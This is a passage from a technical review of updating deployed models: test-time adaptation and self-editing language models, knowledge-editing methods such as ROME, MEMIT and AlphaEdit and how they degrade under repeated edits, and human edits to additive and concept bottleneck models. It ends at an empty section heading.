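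Sójka and colleagues examined methods like CoTTA, in which one copy of the model, the teacher, supplies the training targets for another, the student. After each step, the teacher's weights become 99.9% of their old value plus 0.1% of the student's. This averaging should smooth out errors, but the original weights' direct share of the teacher's weights falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 5,000. By then the student's mistakes have affected the teacher's weights, so the teacher produces worse targets.

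As a remedy, the researchers froze the teacher. In a simplified version of CoTTA, this made little difference on one pass through ImageNet-C (28.8% accuracy, against 27.3% with a moving teacher). Over 20 passes, accuracy was 31.3% with the frozen teacher and 7.9% with the moving one, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model. Sójka and colleagues also counted negative flips, which are inputs that the original model got right and the adapted model got wrong. In most experiments, the rate of negative flips rose over time with a moving teacher but stayed level with a frozen one.

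Freezing the teacher also limits how far the student can adapt. Over the 20 passes, the full CoTTA method scored 52.8% with its moving teacher and only 35.4% with a frozen one. But negative flips were still increasing with the moving teacher, and in a run of 100 passes even a teacher that moved ten times more slowly ended well below the frozen one.

RDumb still had the highest average accuracy in Sójka and colleagues' comparison at a batch size of 64, but a frozen-teacher method beat it at a batch size of ten. Most of the methods that kept working throughout these tests continued to use the original weights, through resets, penalties or a frozen copy. CoTTA also restores small random sets of weights to their original values, but this was not enough to keep it working.

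### Language models that train before they answer

A language model can adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Test-time training adds a few training steps on those examples before the model answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied it to ARC, a set of puzzles. Each puzzle illustrates a rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. For each puzzle, they held out one example at a time and asked the model to infer it from the others. They added rotated, flipped and recoloured copies to make up to 250 training cases. They trained a LoRA adapter on these, used it for that puzzle alone and started the next puzzle from the original weights.

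With an 8-billion-weight model, accuracy on the public puzzles rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. Part of that gain came from voting among answers to transformed versions of each puzzle. The process took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one A100 processor, or about seven minutes per puzzle, which is a long wait for one answer. The gain is also weak evidence of how much larger models would improve. In the same comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8%.

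On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language and reasoning tasks, Akyürek and colleagues' model averaged 50.5% accuracy with ten examples in the prompt and 57.8% when it was also trained on them. The training raised accuracy by at least 2 percentage points on twelve tasks and lowered it by at least that much on two. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%, perhaps because the task requires step-by-step calculation and the model had probably seen it in earlier training. Training on each question and answer separately, without the other examples in the prompt, gave an average accuracy of only 51.5%.

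The input can serve as training data even when it contains no worked examples. Language models learn by predicting the next word or word fragment (token), and a prompt of 10,000 tokens provides 9,999 such predictions with known answers. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) proposes training the model on these before it responds, because models often fail to use information in a long prompt even when the prompt fits within their length limit.

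Speed is another reason to adapt a model while it is in use. A standard model looks back over the whole text for each new token, so it is slow on long inputs. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model trained beforehand to compress what it reads into its weights instead. With 3 billion weights, its prediction error fell with longer inputs in the same way as a standard model's, and it ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. However, average prediction error is a weak test of memory, because a model could predict most of a contract well and still fail to retain one clause.

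### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method meant to make lasting changes to a model. The model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, which is a list of statements that follow from the passage. A LoRA update then trains the model on the passage and the self-edit. During development, the researchers tested each updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the text again, and trained the original model to write more self-edits like the most successful ones.

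A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Also training it on statements it had written itself raised this to 39.7%, and teaching it to write better statements, the method called SEAL, raised it to 47.0%. Training on statements from the much larger GPT-4.1 instead gave 46.3%. SEAL scored 43.8% when the model was trained on 200 passages together. Its reported success rate on ARC puzzles was 72.5%, but on only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because test-time training could solve them.

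Zweiger and colleagues then applied self-edits one after another and retested the model on the earlier passages. Its accuracy on them declined gradually as edits accumulated but did not collapse completely. The experiment tested only whether the model retained earlier edits, so it does not show what happened to the model's other abilities. Developing the method also takes a lot of computation. Testing one self-edit requires 30 to 45 seconds of training and evaluation, and one round of 750 such tests took about six hours on two H100 processors.

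*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. SEAL restricts self-edits to training data and training settings. This restriction makes the update procedure easier to inspect, but does not limit how much the resulting weights can change the model's behaviour.

### Temporary and accumulating updates

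Whether old test results still apply depends heavily on whether the system keeps an update after answering. If the system discards it, every input d starts from the same tested weights θ and produces its own temporary version, θ + u_d, so a bad update can affect only one answer. Developers can test the whole procedure, including the training step, on a sample of tasks, and the results are a fair estimate for similar tasks. Each complete run counts as one trial, so a record of failure-free trials can keep growing. Tests of θ without the training step are weaker evidence, as the fall on logical expressions shows. A mathematical proof about θ would have to be extended to every u_d that the procedure could produce.

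If updates accumulate, the weights after n steps are

θ_n = θ + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n,

and they depend on everything the model has processed since release. Two hospitals that install the same version soon have different models, neither of which anyone has tested. Strictly, the record of failure-free trials restarts after every batch. Developers can still test the updating method on long streams of data, but ETA's collapse shows how little a good result on 750,000 images guarantees about 7.5 million.

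Fixed resets are a useful compromise, and for assurance they may be a better choice than Lim and colleagues' partial resets, even though the partial resets were more accurate. Under RDumb's schedule, the model stays within 1,000 updates of a tested checkpoint, so a developer can run many separate stretches of 1,000 updates and treat each as a trial. Partial resets can leave the early layers adapting indefinitely, which removes that limit.

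A maker that lets updates accumulate also needs a way to notice harm without waiting for diagnoses. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents a statistical alarm that needs no labels and keeps working as the model changes. The alarm detected both harmful shifts and collapse, but it may respond too slowly where delays are harmful. It also relies on an assumption that can be checked only with labelled data, so the hospital would still need some confirmed diagnoses from the new scanner.

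## Rewriting single facts in a model's weights

Knowledge editing starts from a fact that someone has chosen, whereas in test-time adaptation nobody decides in advance what a model will learn from its inputs. If a company appoints a new chief executive, a developer can calculate a change to a language model's weights that replaces the old name with the new one. Researchers usually test these edits on short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle".

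### A layer as a store of keys and values

Most language models are transformers, which combine attention layers with feed-forward layers that process each token separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that a feed-forward layer works like a lookup table. The first half of the layer turns its input into a list of numbers, the key k, which reflects a pattern in the text. The second half looks up the key by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. The result, Wk, is another list of numbers, the value, which makes some next words more likely.

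The layer applies the same W to every key, so a change meant for one value can alter others, unlike in a real lookup table, where each fact has its own row.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find the layers that matter for facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran the model three times on each of 1,000 statements. In the first run, they recorded the model's internal signals without changing anything. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one signal from the first run. Restoring the layer 15 signal at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Further tests suggested that the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model matter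 for facts.

A layer that matters for recalling a fact isn't necessarily the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between the results of causal tracing and those of editing. (Other methods choose what to edit by inspecting the concepts a model uses.)

### Changing one fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues built an editing method on this picture, rank-one model editing (ROME). Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the keys that appear in the chosen layer. This gives k. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" but keeps its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. Finally, it changes W so that k returns v, while disturbing the other stored keys as little as possible:

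W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The term v − Wk is the gap between the desired value and the current one. The key covariance C describes how strongly keys in general use each direction, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the change towards directions that other keys use little. The change is one column of numbers times one row, so it has rank one, like the lowest-rank LoRA update.

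A case with two-number keys shows the side effects. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself, and let the edit make k = (1, 0) return v = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), and the formula gives

W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]].

The edited key now returns (0, 1). The key (0, 1) keeps its output because it has no overlap with k. But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k by 0.6, so its value moves by 0.6 times the gap, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). If that key belonged to another Seattle landmark, the edit might also shift the landmark's stored location partway toward Paris.

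### The standard scores

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores:

- Edit success is the share of edited facts for which the model prefers the new answer when asked in the original wording.
- The paraphrase score is the same share when the question is worded differently.
- Locality is the share of other questions, whose answers should stay the same, that the model still gets right after the edit.

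Two datasets supply most of the questions. ZsRE contains ordinary questions and answers, and its locality questions concern randomly chosen facts. Meng and colleagues found that these locality questions are poor at detecting damage, because errors are more likely to spread to related subjects. They therefore made CounterFact, whose locality questions concern similar subjects. Each of its 21,919 records has a false statement to insert, such as a wrong field of work for Pierre Curie. The statements are false so that a model can't score well by giving the same answer it gave before the edit.

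On CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. A model that has lost all its knowledge could therefore score about 50% by chance.

ROME did well on these scores when each test began with a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL. Edit success was 100%, the paraphrase score was 96.4%, and locality fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also had 100% edit success, but its locality was 40.4%. In one example, after researchers used ROME to change Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described Curie as a physician and still gave physics as Robert Millikan's field. After the same edit with MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes, the model gave medicine as Millikan's field too.

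### Editing thousands of facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert many at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the main difference between the methods. ROME requires the new value to be exact, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts together. For one layer, its change is

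Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are their gaps, and C₀ is the key covariance multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count. In the two-number case, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT closes half the gap. The edited key returns (0.5, 0.5), and the key (0.6, 0.8) also moves half as far as under ROME, to (0.3, 1.1).

MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, it uses six layers. The first closes about a sixth of the gap, the next about a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recalculates the keys each time because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 ZsRE facts in one batch, edit success was 96.7%, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, edit success was 21.0% and accuracy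 on unrelated facts was 0.9%.

In practice, corrections arrive over months. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to insert up to 2,000 facts into GPT-J one after another. MEMIT forgot far fewer of its earlier edits than ROME did, but locality declined steadily.

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, designed for sequential editing, confines each change to directions that the stored keys do not use. If K₀ holds those keys, AlphaEdit calculates a projection matrix P with PK₀ = 0 and applies changes of the form ΔP. Then

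(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so every key in K₀ keeps its value, however large Δ is. A further term discourages changes to facts from earlier edits.

In the two-number case, suppose (0, 1) is the only stored key. The direction (1, 0) is free, so AlphaEdit can change the value of k = (1, 0) without changing the value of the stored key. If (0.6, 0.8) is stored as well, the two keys together use the whole plane, and AlphaEdit can't change anything. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but hardly any direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treated a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the keys use it, was below 0.01. They also estimated K₀ from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. The guarantee is therefore approximate and covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

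Their results show a gap between theory and practice. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, AlphaEdit had 98.9% edit success, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its locality was 67.9%, better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%.

### Successful edits in a ruined model

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same three scores with the original code and models, but the edited models' text was often incoherent. Fixing a likely fault in the text-generation program helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. They couldn't establish whether the rest of the problem came from the code or the edits.

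AlphaEdit also failed on two newer kinds of model. On Gemma 2, edit success reached only 45% on CounterFact and 0.4% on ZsRE. One possible reason is that the formula ignores an extra step in Gemma, which rescales the output of the feed-forward layers. Suresh and Hariharan also took four models on which AlphaEdit had worked at 2,000 edits and continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, success on CounterFact was 48–49% for all four, about chance level. GPT-J's score returned to 98% at 10,000 edits, but the researchers could not tell whether the recovery was real. Llama 3's score on a general knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and the model also became worse at telling which prompts to refuse.

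Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found collapse much earlier. The study made 1,000 CounterFact edits and then ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. With published settings, three of five pairings of model and method ended up near chance:

| Model and method | MMLU after 1,000 edits |
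|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 24.3% |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 21.3% |

The unedited Qwen model scored 62.8%. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked normal, so a developer who relied on these standard scores could have released any of the five models. Anand estimated the key covariance from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which might have made AlphaEdit and MEMIT more harmful than usual. That would not explain the collapse under LoRA, and the standard scores should have shown the damage whatever its cause.

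### Harm that accuracy does not reveal

Anand also tested a gentler version of LoRA, with settings chosen for edit success and locality. After 1,000 edits, Qwen's MMLU score matched the original to four decimal places, but the model had become worse at weighing evidence, including on unedited facts.

Deployed language models often receive documents from a search system that may contradict what the model has memorised. Anand gave the model passages that agreed or disagreed with its original answer to a question, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. A cautious system could answer only when this margin is large. But after the gentle edits, the error rate in the quarter of cases with the largest margins rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random changes of the same size in the same layers did almost no harm, so the size of the update does not explain the damage.

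In a fuller test, the model received a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the gentle LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT. Real searches rarely return such a difficult mixture, so the typical loss may be smaller. Besides the MMLU score, a simple test of text prediction would have shown that something had changed, because the model's perplexity roughly tripled, from 9.8 to 29.0.

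Whether a model gives an edited fact can also depend on the form of the question. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 ZsRE facts into an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model with each of three methods. They tested each fact with an open question and with a choice between the old and new answers. With RLEdit, which learns its weight changes by reinforcement learning, the model wrote the new answer to 72.5% of the open questions but picked it in only 41.9% of the choices, compared with 33.7% before any edit. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. With AlphaEdit, the two rates were almost the same, at 78.0% and 79.4%.

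They conclude that some edits imitate the target answer without replacing the old memory. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the edits damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Either way, a developer can't infer from its answers to open questions alone that the model will use the new fact elsewhere. Even with AlphaEdit, a passage supporting the old answer sharply reduced how often the model chose the new one, to 5.9%.

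Many published scores are also too high because the tests use teacher forcing. The model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct tokens before it, so an early mistake cannot cause later ones. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, AlphaEdit's edit success was 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it.

Restoring a saved checkpoint is a much safer way to undo an edit than making another edit, which doesn't restore the original model. Gu and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts, replaced them with conflicting ones, and then reinserted the original facts. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the intended answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third.

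### Why repeated edits damage a model

Two recent explanations look at how an edit affects different directions in a layer. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a layer's signals vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the signal by c in a direction where its typical size is s, the relative change is

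R = |c| / s.

In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the typical signal is about 40 million times larger in the strongest direction than in the weakest. A shift of a given size is therefore about 40 million times larger, relative to the typical signal, in the weakest direction than in the strongest. If many edits push in the same direction, the effect grows in proportion to their number.

This argument shows that edits can greatly distort weak signals, but the model may not need those signals. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and report correlations with performance as further evidence. For ROME and MEMIT, larger relative changes went with lower edit success (correlations of −0.86 and −0.96). For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant, so the theory explains less about the method designed to avoid this kind of damage.

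Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, studied the weights instead of the signals. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate input-output patterns, each with its own strength. Keeping only the strongest patterns, up to 5% of the total strength, preserved 62.6% of a Llama 3 model's performance on a set of language tasks. Adding noise to the strong patterns did severe damage, while adding the same amount to the weakest did almost none. Over 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds, the strongest patterns gradually drifted from their original directions, and performance fell rapidly after the tenth round.

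The two papers measure different things, so their findings on whether strong or weak directions are fragile need not conflict. A weak signal can change greatly relative to its normal size without much effect on the answers, and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on the answers directly. They also tested a remedy, REVIVE, which removes any part of an edit that would affect the strongest patterns. It made several existing methods more stable over 10,000 edits. After that many ZsRE edits to Llama 3, MEMIT with REVIVE had 83.5% edit success, whereas MEMIT alone had broken down. This test is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but removing part of each edit also makes the edit smaller, which might explain some of the improvement.

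In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to keep the weights numerically stable. They point out that repeated additions increase the edited matrix's norm and its condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest non-zero one. Their method, MOSE, instead multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix, a rotation or reflection that leaves both quantities unchanged. They report that models kept 95.7% of their general abilities.

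An edit can keep size stable and still change other stored facts. In the two-number case, a quarter turn sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as the edit requires, but it also sends (0, 1) to (−1, 0), whereas ROME would have left (0, 1) unchanged. MOSE therefore has to include the old facts in its calculation and choose the rotation that best fits both old and new values.

### Making sequential edits equal to one batch

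If inserting 10,000 facts together works and inserting them one by one fails, the problem may lie in the sequential procedure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, argued this and derived a sequential method that gives exactly the same weights as one batch. With old and new facts weighted equally, the weights after j edits are

W_j = W₀ + B_j A_j⁻¹,

where A_j = C₀ + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ and B_j = Σ (vᵢ − W₀kᵢ)kᵢᵀ.

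The sums run over all the edits so far. A new fact adds one term to each sum, so the method does not need to store the old facts separately. Each term uses a key and value calculated with the original weights W₀, so earlier edits cannot distort that term.

Liu and colleagues also derived limits on how large the weights can become. The limit on the added weight grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits. It grows with the logarithm of that number for methods that protect earlier facts, such as AlphaEdit, which means a roughly tenfold increase between the first edit and the 10,000th. It stays constant for the new method. These limits assume that the keys and gaps stay within fixed bounds, an assumption that can fail as a model approaches collapse.

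In the experiments, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into Qwen3-8B one at a time. Edit success fell only from 98.8% at 1,000 edits to 91.3% at 10,000, and MMLU from 72.5% to 70.5%. This is strong evidence against the view that sequential editing must destroy a model. The other scores were less impressive. The paraphrase score fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, so the model missed about half of the reworded questions, and locality was 11.3% at 1,000 edits and 8.8% at 10,000. (This study counted only the model's most probable answer, a stricter standard than CounterFact's usual one, so the locality figures are not comparable with AlphaEdit's 67.9%.)

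The equivalence is also exact only when the method edits one layer, or several layers with independent targets. In standard MEMIT, a change to one layer alters the keys in the next. Rounding errors can accumulate too.

Where the equivalence holds, it helps assurance because the final weights depend on which facts the developer inserted and not on their order. Another team could reproduce the weights from a list of those facts, and the developer could remove a fact by subtracting its two terms. By contrast, when Anand applied the same 1,000 gentle LoRA edits to Mistral in three different orders, the harm to its weighing of evidence varied more than threefold. But the equivalence doesn't show that the edits are safe. Each new W_j still produces a new model, and Liu and colleagues did not test how that model weighs documents against memory.

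### Facts that follow from an edited fact

Changing one fact should often change others. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France and would no longer be a Seattle landmark. ROME does not compute these consequences when it changes the weights. Meng and colleagues note that its edits work in one direction, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

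Ren and colleagues measured this with a portability score, the share of questions a model answers correctly when the answers follow from an edited fact. The questions involve aliases, reversed relations and simple chains of reasoning. After AlphaEdit had inserted a full set of ZsRE facts into Llama 3.1 8B one after another, the model correctly answered 69.5% of questions about the edited facts but only 8.6% of questions whose answers depended on those facts. A model with poor portability can be inconsistent, for example by giving a drug's new maximum dose when asked directly but using the old one when calculating a prescription.

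Edits can also fail in models that reason step by step before answering. Ren and colleagues found that such a model could start with the new fact, then recall the outdated one in its reasoning and return to the old answer. Sometimes it invented an explanation to reconcile the two facts.

### Keeping the fact outside the weights

A developer can avoid most of these problems by supplying the new fact in the prompt. A fixed instruction is enough for a few facts. If there are many, the developer can keep them in an external store and use a search step to add the relevant ones to each question. Ren and colleagues compared a simple system of this kind, SCR, with weight editing on a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. They also tested GRACE, which stores replacement signals for the network's hidden layers instead of text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after a sequence of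 ZsRE edits.

| Method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Unrelated question | Question that follows from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

SCR did best by a wide margin on everything except unrelated questions, where it matched the unedited model. GRACE also preserved the unrelated answers but failed on paraphrases, so an external store helps only if the system recognises when a stored item applies. SCR still missed more than half of the questions whose answers followed from an edit.

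One clear advantage of weight editing is that the edited model answers as quickly as before. SCR adds facts faster than weight editing does, but each answer takes longer because the system has to search the store and process a longer prompt. For a model that must answer millions of short questions about a small, stable set of facts, that delay could matter more than the time spent editing.

For assurance, the external store is usually easier to defend because the tested weights θ stay the same. When the search step finds nothing relevant, the model receives the same prompt and computes the same function as before. Earlier tests of those questions still apply, provided that someone has checked that the search step adds nothing to their prompts. When it does add a fact, the longer prompt is a new input that the old tests may not cover. The model must also rely on the supplied text to the right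 degree. In Anand's stress test, even the unedited model was right only 59.2% of the time when the documents conflicted, and weight edits made this worse, so combining the two approaches needs a separate test.

The store also gives a readable record of every change, and deleting an entry undoes that change. Weight edits leave no such record unless the developer keeps one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of a ROME edit can help identify the edited layer from the weights, which would be useful to someone who receives a model of unknown history. Anyone who has the original checkpoint can subtract its weights from the new ones to find which layers changed, but this doesn't show how the change affects the model's answers.

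## Corrections that people make by hand

With ROME or MEMIT, a person chooses the new fact, but an algorithm computes weight changes that nobody can read. Other methods let a person see and change part of what the model uses, such as a curve, a named concept or an internal feature. The less of the model a person can read, the harder it is to know everything an edit will do.

### Redrawing a curve

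Additive models are among the easiest to read. Each input has its own curve, and the model adds up the values:

s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k).

For a yes-or-no outcome, the score s is the log odds, and the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If x₁ is a patient's age, a plot of f₁ shows how age affects the score.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a model of this kind, with ten added terms for pairs of inputs, to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. The model was meant to help decide which patients to admit to hospital. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than that of the less readable methods they tried. The model gave patients with asthma a lower predicted risk of death. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment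 worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide on admissions could send home people who needed that care.

A project in the 1990s had already found the same pattern in a set of learned rules. Its researchers knew ways to fix the asthma problem, but they decided against trying their more accurate neural networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues could look at the additive model's other curves, and they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason.

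They suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. To see what deletion does, suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and the term adds −0.9 to their scores and +0.1 to everyone else's, so that it averages zero. Suppose also that the hospital admits anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%.

| Patient | Asthma | Score before and after | Risk before and after | Decision after the edit |
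|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | −2.80, −1.90 | 5.7%, 13.0% | Newly admitted |
| B | Yes | −4.00, −3.10 | 1.8%, 4.3% | Still sent home |
| C | No | −2.15, −2.25 | 10.4%, 9.5% | Newly sent home |
| D | No | −1.00, −1.10 | 26.9%, 25.0% | Still admitted |

Deleting the asthma term changes every patient's score, and C, who doesn't have asthma, loses a bed. The editor could instead raise the value for patients with asthma from −0.9 to +0.1. Asthma would still make no difference to the score, but only A's and B's scores would change. In both cases the other terms stay the same, so the editor can list everyone affected before release.

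The editor can't work out the right risk for a patient with asthma who does not get intensive care, because the records contain few such patients. Held-out records from the same hospitals have the same gap, so the repaired model may well score slightly worse on them while being safer to use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model is correct for insurers and needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

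Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model is a less predictable repair. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input can change the other curves, because inputs are correlated. The model might then learn some of the same pattern from wheezing, which is also in the records.

### Editors who disagree or misread the curve

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors and other experts edit such curves without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, smooth it or force it to rise steadily. The tool shows how the edit affects accuracy, overall and for subgroups, and logs the edits, which the user can undo.

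The team used it on the pneumonia model, where predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100. They raised the risk to that of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000, this affected 28 people, a disproportionate number of them women, and added two false alarms. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop was probably an error caused by having so few patients of that age, but allowed that people who live that long may be unusually robust. The edit was therefore cautious, but nobody knows if it was right.

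A physician on the team also edited a sepsis model trained on the records of 26,564 children. The model gave children with very low blood pressure a lower risk than those with moderately low pressure, which made no clinical sense. The physician raised the risk scores for very low pressure, even though the lowest readings were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a prostate cancer model differently, since false alarms are the greater danger there. The team planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital, which would give much better evidence than accuracy on old records.

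They also asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, because such applicants may have little experience of credit. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because other inputs already covered inexperience and the other because he or she didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third would not edit the curve without asking finance experts, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed out the bumps. All seven gave the tool the top rating for enjoyment, but that doesn't show that their edits were sound. One participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted.

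An editor can also misread a curve. In the pneumonia records, a heart rate of zero meant that the rate was normal or hadn't been measured, and 91% of patients had this value. An editor who took the zero literally and raised its score would increase the predicted risk for all of them. GAM Changer's accuracy display would probably reveal an error of that size, but a similar misreading that affected 28 patients could easily go unnoticed.

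### Correcting a named concept

An X-ray has no column for age or blood pressure, so there is no simple curve to redraw. A concept bottleneck model makes an image model partly readable by splitting it in two. One network, g, predicts concepts that people have named in advance, and a second, f, uses only those concepts to give the answer:

ŷ = f(g(x)).

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained models to predict ten concepts from a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and to use those concepts to grade arthritis on a four-level scale. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, they can correct that concept, and the model recalculates the grade from the corrected concepts.

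The best versions had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the split did not reduce accuracy. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers simulated these corrections by replacing the predicted concepts with the values recorded in the dataset, so the result assumes a person who never makes a mistake, and no radiologist took part. On a task with 200 bird species, the concept models did somewhat worse than an ordinary network before any corrections, and they improved greatly only after several.

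Correcting one patient's concepts changes no weights, so it isn't an update, and a mistake affects only that patient unless the system stores the correction. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory that reuses a person's corrections on similar new inputs. This saves work, but one wrong correction can affect many later cases, and a new memory entry can change the system's answers just as new weights can.

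### True corrections that make the answer worse

The editor can see how a correction changes the grade, but not all the information that the overwritten number carried. A concept's value can carry information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model outputs 0.6 for "bone spur" when a knee has a spur and mild arthritis, and 0.9 when it has a spur and severe arthritis. Both numbers mean that a spur is present, but f has learned to infer the severity from them as well. If a radiologist looks at a mild case, confirms the spur and correctly enters 1, the correction pushes the grade towards severe.

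Koh and colleagues found that correcting a model's concepts by hand can make its predictions worse. In a model whose training put little weight on getting the concepts right, replacing the concepts it predicted with the true ones slightly increased its error. They also found that two models with similar accuracy could respond very differently to corrections, so a developer has to test the effect of corrections directly.

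Training can reduce the problem. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises extra information in the concepts, and the resulting models became steadily more accurate as simulated users corrected more groups of concepts.

Correct information can still cause new errors. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers strengthened every concept that was truly present in an image. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, this fixed 41.08% of the model's errors and made 2.67% of its correct answers wrong. On the bird dataset, it fixed 60.67% of the errors and made 9.92% of the correct answers wrong. Accuracy on birds rose from 76.46% to 83.16%, but the corrections caused about one new error for every two they fixed.

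### What happens when real people make the corrections

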